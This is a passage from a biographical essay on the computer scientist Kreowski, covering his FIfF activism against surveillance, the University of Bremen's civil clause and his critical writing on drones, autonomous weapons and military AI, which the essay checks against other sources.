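Kreowski was a member of FIfF's board from 1993 to 1997 and its chairman from November 2003 to November 2009. The association's office has been in Bremen since 2001, and he played a large part in organising all four annual conferences held there up to 2009.

The 2001 conference began seventeen days after the attacks of 11 September. The organisers changed the theme of a planned panel to computing and war. Kreowski and Parnas were among the speakers, and a Bremen radio station broadcast the panel live. The members also adopted an appeal because they feared that governments would use the attacks as a pretext to weaken data protection, treat all Muslims as suspects and extend surveillance of everyone. The appeal referred to the right to "informational self-determination", roughly a say over what happens to one's own data, which the Federal Constitutional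 Court had recognised in 1983 when it stopped a national census.

As chairman, Kreowski addressed surveillance as a problem for his profession in particular. In a 2007 passage that Streibl quotes, he wrote that almost all plans to monitor citizens more closely would be unthinkable without information technology, and that turning technology against people makes them distrust it. On 11 October 2008 he spoke in Berlin at "Freiheit statt Angst" (freedom instead of fear), a demonstration against surveillance that drew tens of thousands of people.

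A few months later he wrote to the members in *FIfF-Kommunikation* about a new law that made telephone and internet companies store everyone's connection data for six months. "We are all suspects", he commented. He was just as angry about companies, above all Deutsche Bahn, the national railway, which had secretly checked the data of most of its employees to look for corruption. He thought a mass complaint against the storage law had some chance of success, and in March 2010 the Constitutional Court declared the law void. After his time as chairman he continued this work and co-edited the *Grundrechte-Report*, a yearly review of civil rights in Germany, for 2019 and 2020. The Universität Bremen's *List of all publications* for his research group also includes an article he wrote with Aaron Lye on police technology (2019) and his eight-page essay on computing and society "from the viewpoint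 of a theoretical computer scientist" (2016).

### Bremen's civil clause

On 14 May 1986 the Academic Senate, the highest decision-making body of the University of Bremen, rejected any involvement in research with a military use or aim. The university was to keep topics and funds that could serve armaments research open to public discussion and turn them down if necessary. In June 1991 the Senate added a rule that new staff were to do no military research in Bremen and should preferably not come from armaments research. *Bestehende Zivilklauseln* (2018), published by Hochschulen für den Frieden, reproduces this rule.

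Germans call a commitment of this kind a Zivilklausel, or civil clause. In a 2015 article, Kreowski described the history of Bremen's clause as an object lesson in seven stages.

The clause came under pressure when OHB, a Bremen space company, agreed to fund a professorship in space technology for ten years. The student committee, the AStA der Universität Bremen (2011), pointed out in a leaflet that OHB's satellites serve military reconnaissance as well as civil purposes. The left-wing weekly Jungle World reported that in February 2011, 63 Bremen academics objected in an open letter to the growing influence of companies on research and singled out this professorship. The rector, Wilfried Müller, replied that the professorship was for basic research. He also wanted to "update" the clause, citing geopolitical changes. Universität Bremen's management argued in *University Management Stands by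 OHB Endowed Professorship* that many courses and projects would be impossible without money from industry.

An earlier project shows how hard the clause is to apply. The defence ministry had financed research on data transmission with OHB as the main contractor, and about 100,000 euros went to the university over three years. In a statement, the university's management defended the project as basic research whose results were available to everyone. The German Research Foundation, a civil funding body, later paid for work that built on it. The project was military research if judged by its original funding, but probably not if judged by its content. The 1986 wording covers military "use" as well as military aims, and according to Kreowski himself, almost any good result in computing has a military use, so the clause taken literally would rule out much of his department's work.

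According to the AStA der Universität Bremen (2012), OHB had threatened to withdraw the professorship if the clause stayed. The Academic Senate nevertheless confirmed the clause on 25 January 2012, by a very large majority according to Streibl's *Bremer Universität bestätigt Zivilklausel* (2012), and added that the university pursues only civil aims. But the rector had stated that breaches would bring no sanctions, and the Arbeitskreis Militär & Universität (2014), a student working group, complained that compliance with civil clauses is ultimately up to the researchers. In November 2013 journalists revealed that the Pentagon was paying for research at German universities, including some with a civil clause, according to Humanistische Union's *Kriegsrelevante Forschung an deutschen Universitäten* (2014). Bremen's student committee spoke of renewed breaches at its university.

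The main argument against civil clauses is academic freedom, which the German constitution protects. Horn (2012), a professor of public law in Marburg, objected that they legally bind research to a political aim and exclude even work that merely could have a military use. In *Streit um die Zivilklausel*, the jurist Stuby summarises Horn as fearing universities with an official political line, and finds this fear exaggerated. Horn has a point about individual researchers, because a Senate majority can restrict their freedom just as a government can. In Bremen, though, nobody could enforce the clause, so it restricted researchers only weakly and did little to prevent the research its supporters opposed.

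On 19 March 2015 the state parliament wrote the civil clause into Bremen's higher education law, with the votes of the Social Democrats, the Greens and the Left. The Universität Bremen had raised constitutional objections. The law requires every public university in the state to adopt a civil clause and a procedure for complying with it, and allows a commission to oversee this. Hurwitz and Rundé (2020) complained in FIfF's journal that the university still had no transparent procedure.

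In 2016 Kreowski invoked the clause against the neighbouring Hochschule Bremen, which had reserved nine places for the German armed forces in a computing degree for women. Its spokesman said that the six soldiers enrolled would do only administrative work and that the curriculum contained nothing military. In a press report reproduced by the Bundesvereinigung Opfer der NS-Militärjustiz, Kreowski asked who could guarantee that the soldiers would not receive further training later. His argument extends the clause from research to students' future careers, a much broader reading than the Senate's 1986 wording.

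The clause has since lost political support. By March 2025 the Christian Democrats were attacking it, according to the newspaper taz. On 18 February 2026 the liberal FDP's group in the Bremen state parliament moved to abolish it without replacement, as part of a "science freedom law". The clause was still in force then, and the motion only asks the state government to draft the new law, so parliament would have to vote again before the clause could be abolished.

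### A dissertation on mathematics and warfare

On 18 July 2018 Thomas Gruber defended a doctoral thesis in Bremen on the links between mathematics, computing and modern warfare at German universities. Kreowski was his supervisor and first examiner. In the preface to *Verquickung der mathematischen und informatischen Forschung an zivilen deutschen Hochschulen* (Gruber, 2018), Gruber recalls wanting to write his master's thesis in Augsburg on the same subject. A mathematics professor there thought the topic important and was willing to supervise it, but warned that this would make him unpopular with his colleagues and might sideline him academically. Gruber finished his degree without it and looked for somewhere to do a doctorate on the topic.

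His experience in industry as an intern and student employee resembles what Kreowski described in 1986. He found it extremely difficult to avoid military problems in manufacturing, and it often took some effort to find out that a problem was military. Employers presented the tasks as interesting puzzles and kept them general so that they could sell the product to both civilian and military customers.

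Gruber also gives figures for direct military funding. Between 2000 and 2015, the defence ministry's annual spending on research at universities rose from four to seven million euros. Research institutes outside the universities received about 56 million euros from the ministry in 2015, and a group of Fraunhofer defence institutes got another 63 million in basic funding. These figures are consistent with Kreowski's remark that openly military projects make up a small part of university research. His larger claim, about civil research that the military also uses, is much harder to check, because when members of parliament have asked for figures on dual-use projects and research funded by arms companies, governments have often refused to answer or classified the answers.

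The thesis therefore relies on case studies from cryptology, game theory, artificial intelligence and applied mathematics. One is a study done for the defence ministry on the discrete logarithm, a problem on which many encryption methods depend. Another is the presence of the National Security Agency, the American signals intelligence service, at a mathematics conference in 2009. Gruber chose projects he considered typical of each field. They document that the connections exist, but such a selection cannot be used to estimate how much of the research in these fields has them.

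## Writing on drones and military AI since 2011

In December 2011 FIfF's journal, FIfF-Kommunikation, reprinted Kreowski's 1986 lecture with a new article of his in the issue *Killerroboter, Cyberwar & Co*. In it he asked whether killer robots belong before a war-crimes court. The United States had by then been attacking suspected militants with drones for about ten years, and crews on the ground decided when to fire. Kreowski expected future drones to decide this themselves once they had a general order. He asked whether such machines could obey the laws of war, which forbid attacks on civilians.

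He thought that most attacks with remote-controlled drones already broke these laws, and wrote that they had killed far more civilians than enemy fighters. The best-known count does not support the second claim. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a newsroom in London, estimated that American drones killed 2,515 to 4,026 people in Pakistan between 2004 and 2018, including 424 to 969 civilians. Kreowski later also objected that such attacks carry out death sentences without a trial, an argument that does not depend on the share of civilians among the dead.

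### Can a program obey the laws of war?

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, had argued that ethical machines were possible and desirable in combat, because robots never panic and can refuse an order without fearing the consequences. Kreowski responded with arguments from the theory of computation. According to a thesis from 1936, a Turing machine, a formal model of a bookkeeper, can compute whatever any computer can. If so, there are problems that no program on any computer can solve. Some programs also take longer than anyone can wait, and hardly anyone proves that a program does exactly what it should. Attempts to program ethical behaviour could meet any of these obstacles, and Kreowski wrote that he would not be surprised if such behaviour turned out to be uncomputable.

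This argument shows only that there could be a problem. Uncomputability concerns programs that must give the right answer for every one of infinitely many inputs. A weapon has a limited number of sensor readings and a few seconds to react, and its designers can make it hold fire in doubtful cases. Nobody has shown that human soldiers can solve uncomputable problems either.

Kreowski had a better argument, based on the wording of the laws of war. They exist only in ordinary language and have no unambiguous interpretation. For instance, the expected harm to civilians must not be excessive compared with the military advantage, but no formula defines "excessive". In *Wie autonom sind sogenannte autonome Waffensysteme*, a talk he gave in Berlin, Kreowski (2018) explained that to test or verify a program, engineers have to compare it with a precise model of correct behaviour, and that no such model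 exists for ethics.

He also said in the talk that almost all planning and decision problems are NP-hard, which means nobody knows a fast and exact method for solving them. Autonomous weapons would therefore have to kill "heuristically" and approximately. But soldiers also decide approximately, and a program that makes mistakes might still make fewer than the panicking soldiers Arkin compares robots with. Kreowski does not discuss this comparison in either text.

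Dederer (2018), a professor of public and international law in Passau, reports in *Letale Autonome Waffensysteme (LAWS)* that most lawyers do not consider autonomous weapons unlawful in themselves. They focus on whether armed forces can use them lawfully, which some see mainly as a technical problem that engineers can in principle overcome. Kreowski denies that this is a technical problem engineers can overcome. He wants to ban these weapons like chemical and biological ones, and compares them to landmines, which cannot tell a soldier from a civilian. He thinks commanders, not robots, belong in court, and he does not absolve the programmers, because "they will know what they are doing".

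In the 2018 talk he also criticised the word "autonomous". How humans and animals come to act on their own is largely unexplained, whereas a weapon runs planning and decision procedures that people wrote. People still intervene, but earlier, when their intervention is much harder to control. Kreowski suspects that many who promote such systems blur this difference on purpose. His own "autonomous units" for logistics are autonomous only in the technical sense.

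### Armed drones for the Bundeswehr

In 2015 Kreowski contributed the article "Unmanned weapon systems: not without computer science" to FIfF-Kommunikation's *Rüstung und Informatik*. In *Gegen bewaffnete Drohnen für die Bundeswehr*, a statement from the autumn of 2020, he explains that such systems depend on computer science because programs control a drone's flight, its search for targets and its link to the ground station. At the time, the Bundeswehr, Germany's armed forces, was leasing five Heron TP drones from Israel for over a billion euros, and parliament was considering whether to arm them.

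Supporters mainly argued that armed drones would protect soldiers in their camps abroad. Kreowski mocks this argument by repeating it three times in a row. He asks how many attacks five drones in two places could stop, what would happen if the enemy had air defences, and whether armed drones would tempt governments into riskier missions. He suggests that soldiers would also be safe if Germany did not send them abroad. His most serious question is how anyone would prevent the next step to autonomous drones, since the same argument could be used to justify them.

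He also wrongly claimed that enemy attacks had killed no German soldiers in the previous ten years. Attacks in Afghanistan killed several in 2011 and another in May 2013.

Kreowski expected the Social Democrats to give way. They refused in December 2020 but agreed a year later, when they formed a government with the Greens and the FDP. In April 2022 parliamentary committees approved the purchase of missiles for the drones.

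A contribution to a volume from the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a foundation close to the Christian Democrats, argues that the Bundeswehr should go on using autonomy in weapons, as it already does in the Patriot air defence system and on its frigates. The contribution also warns that unregulated use would bring serious risks, such as attacks for which nobody is responsible. Kreowski's main argument hardly applies to systems that shoot at incoming missiles, because they rarely have to tell soldiers from civilians. But these systems still make fatal mistakes. During the Iraq war in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three airmen.

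### From the Strategic Computing Initiative to combat clouds

Kreowski's longest recent text on military AI is *Künstliche Intelligenz im Dienst des Militärs* (2023), written with Lye. It covers forty years of military AI, starting with the US Strategic Computing Initiative of 1983. Its scope is wider than the killer robots that the public strongly associates with military AI. Klaus (2022) observes this association in *Wars without LAWS*, a paper for a Bundeswehr think tank in Hamburg.

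The Pentagon launched the initiative in response to a civilian Japanese programme for a new generation of computers. It aimed to develop a voice assistant for air force pilots, a battle management system for the navy and self-driving vehicles for the army. All three relied on expert systems, programs that apply rules obtained from specialists. The vehicles were expected to need about 5,000 rules and to apply them a hundred times faster than was then possible. The initiative had no quick successes, and the Pentagon cut it back. According to the article, its budget was almost half a billion dollars, but the historians Alex Roland and Philip Shiman, whose book the article cites, put the extra spending at a billion.

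Kreowski and his co-author regard the initiative as the start of the military use of AI, which they say had been a fairly civil field until then. This is true of the founding workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956, which the Rockefeller Foundation paid for and whose proposal did not mention armaments, but not of the following decades. From 1963 the Pentagon's research agency ARPA (now DARPA) was the main sponsor of AI at MIT and Stanford, and it later paid for the robot Shakey and a large programme on speech recognition. Much of this money came with few military conditions, which may be what they mean by "civil". But from 1973 Edward Feigenbaum and colleagues developed a program for ARPA that interpreted underwater sound to find ships and submarines. It is odd that Kreowski made an exception for AI, because he had warned in his 1986 lecture that military research often looks civil.

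Kreowski and Lye are right that the three aims of 1983 are still typical of military AI. In 2025 Kreowski added that working systems now exist for all three.

#### Autonomy as a software update

Drones already fly and navigate largely by themselves. Kreowski and Lye consider full autonomy, where the drone also decides when to fire, technically just a software update. Manufacturers may have installed it long ago without switching it on. This is compatible with Kreowski's view that nobody can program ethics, because it is fairly easy to make a drone fire at whatever its camera classifies as a tank, but much harder to make it fire only when the law allows it.

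Developments in Ukraine partly support the claim. When jamming cuts the radio link, some drones now steer themselves over the last few hundred metres. Doing so usually requires an extra computer module as well as software, and the pilot still chooses the target.

To show how quickly AI could replace pilots, the article describes a simulated dogfight in August 2020 in which a program beat a human F-16 pilot five to nil. It wrongly attributes the program to Google's DeepMind, perhaps because DeepMind had made the learning method famous. Heron Systems, a small Maryland company, won the contest, which DARPA had organised. The program had an advantage that no real pilot has, because the simulation gave it its opponent's exact position. Still, less than three years later DARPA announced that such programs had flown a real F-16, with a safety pilot on board.

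#### FCAS and the networks behind the weapons

The Future Combat Air System (FCAS) is a joint project of Germany, France and Spain. It centres on a new fighter jet, which Kreowski and Lye think might not need a pilot. Swarms of armed and unarmed drones are to fly with it, and an "Air Combat Cloud" is to connect everything almost in real time. In 2018 Airbus tested a small version, with five drones commanded by a person in a Learjet. In a 2019 paper, the German army imagines up to 15,000 autonomous aircraft forming swarms for various tasks.

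In the interview in FIfF-Kommunikation's *Datenschutz überall* (2024), Kreowski put the development costs of FCAS at 100 billion euros or more, and the costs of buying and running it at five times as much. He called the aim of worldwide air supremacy crazy and thought the project might still fail for lack of money. It did get into serious trouble in 2025, but because the French manufacturer Dassault and Airbus could not agree on who would lead the development of the fighter. The governments missed their own end-of-year deadline for a solution.

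Battle management gets less public attention than drones, but Kreowski and Lye consider it at least as important. The US Navy's battle management system of the 1980s was to consist of five expert systems: one to monitor which ships were ready, one to compare the strength of the two sides, one to simulate possible actions, and two to draw up plans and strategies. Today's systems do much the same with far more data. The Bundeswehr wants to connect up to 25,000 vehicles and 155,000 soldiers. In the United States, the military and the intelligence services have moved much of their data to Amazon and other commercial cloud providers, which gives these companies an important role in warfare.

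Kreowski took this up again in a 2025 article about AI and the arms industry, reprinted in FIfF-Kommunikation (2025). His examples include Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines data from many sources for military planners, and Thunderforge, a Pentagon project that uses language models to speed up planning. He doubts that the technology companies understand military strategy and thinks their systems may fall far short of what the companies promise. But he argues that even an imaginary advantage makes war more likely if a government believes in it.

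His worst example is Lavender, a system the Israeli army used to identify tens of thousands of suspected Hamas members in Gaza. Kreowski writes that the army accepted up to 100 additional deaths per target. His source, the magazine +972, reported such numbers only for senior commanders, and 15 or 20 for ordinary members. The army denied that the system picks targets and described it as a database for analysts. According to the magazine, officers approved each target but often spent only about 20 seconds on it. If that is right, Lavender is not an autonomous weapon, and a ban on such weapons would not affect it. The danger is closer to the one in Kreowski's 1986 story, in which a president believes a computer's false alarm.

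### The talks in Geneva and the war in Ukraine

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations in Geneva since 2014. Kreowski counted 26 states in favour of a ban in 2018 and 30 in 2020. Germany was not among them, although its government had promised in 2018 to work for a worldwide ban. German governments have preferred to prohibit only weapons entirely beyond human control and regulate the rest.

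The Geneva group decides by consensus, so a single state can block a decision. In 2023 Kreowski and Lye saw no prospect of a ban because Russia, the United States and many others opposed it. The group then received a mandate to work out by 2026 elements of an agreement that did not have to be a treaty. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly voted 166 to 3 for additional talks, with Russia among the three against, but there is still no treaty.

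The war in Ukraine has since made drones far more important. In 2018 Kreowski had stated that drones fly only where there are no air defences. He published a first assessment of the drone war in Ukraine in 2022, and a year later he and Lye wrote that armed drones also matter when two armies fight each other. They thought that air defences can shoot drones down fairly easily, but that some will get through if many attack at once. Russia now regularly attacks this way. Kyiv Dialogue's *Ukraine Air War Monitor* (2026) counted a record 6,722 drones and missiles in April 2026.

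Kreowski and Lye also wrote that drones are an additional element of war and would replace other weapons only in the medium term, if at all. This underestimated drones. According to The Week's *Death from above*, they have become the main weapon of the war in Ukraine and cause up to 80% of casualties on both sides. RUSI's *The Dronization of War* puts Ukraine's supply at around 9,000 drones a day.

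German officers have drawn conclusions from this. Rapp (2024), a lieutenant colonel, studied the Ukrainian general Valerii Zaluzhnyi's proposals for using drones in large numbers. Rapp expects land warfare to change very soon and wants Germany to develop its own concepts for attack and defence with drones. In *Kriegstüchtig(er) durch KI*, Werner (2026) recommends ways to use AI to make the Bundeswehr more fit for war.

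Kreowski, Lye and Margita Zallmann responded to such demands on behalf of FIfF in 2024. They want Germany to become capable of peace rather than fit for war, and call for peace negotiations and an end to current wars. Their position leaves open what a country under attack should do if the attacker refuses to negotiate.

### Cyberpeace and the thinking machine

The three authors wrote this in connection with Cyberpeace, a campaign that FIfF had started in 2014. The American intelligence contractor Edward Snowden had revealed the worldwide surveillance of telecommunications, and the campaign aimed to show that the same technology also serves war. In 2015 it called on Germany to give up cyberweapons and work for an international ban. In its appeal, the campaign stated that cyberweapons leave no physical traces and that arms control agreements therefore have no basis, but it did not explain how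 a ban could then work. Besides lectures and a short film, the campaign organised "crypto parties", where people learn to encrypt their messages. It lost momentum around 2019, and in 2024 its organisers were still unsure how to continue.

In the interview of the same year, Kreowski called it a myth that computers can solve any problem and that machines will think better than people. He said he knew of no program that could think independently. In 2011 he had described AI's achievements as imitations of very narrow skills and remarked that a machine that barks is not a dog. The remark about the dog is partly a matter of definition, but the skills are no longer so narrow, since a single language model can now translate, write software and prove theorems. By 2025 Kreowski often found the results of such models impressive, although he expected AI to change society slowly, with many failures and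 at a higher cost than people think.

Kreowski runs a working group on information and society at the Leibniz-Sozietät with the Austrian systems theorist Wolfgang Hofkirchner. In 2021 they edited a book on transhumanism, the idea of overcoming human limits through technology. They have also written about digital humanism, which holds that digital technology should serve human needs. In the interview Kreowski regretted that there is so much less research on the consequences of technology than there is technological development. He would like the two to work together from the start to avoid many mistakes. He suggested that satellites and sensors that can find a single tank could also monitor environmental damage.

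He is suspicious of warnings that AI could wipe out humanity. In his 2025 article he criticises two public statements from 2023, one of them an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, an American organisation concerned with risks from technology. He objects that the statements do not explain how an AI system would develop its own plans or get hold of the means of destruction, and he suspects that they are meant to distract from the real problems. But some signatories had offered explanations elsewhere. Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited AI researchers, published an essay in May 2023 on how AI systems could become dangerous in this way. The suspicion also fits the institute badly, because it had organised a pledge against lethal autonomous weapons in 2018. Kreowski listed that pledge in his Berlin talk that December.
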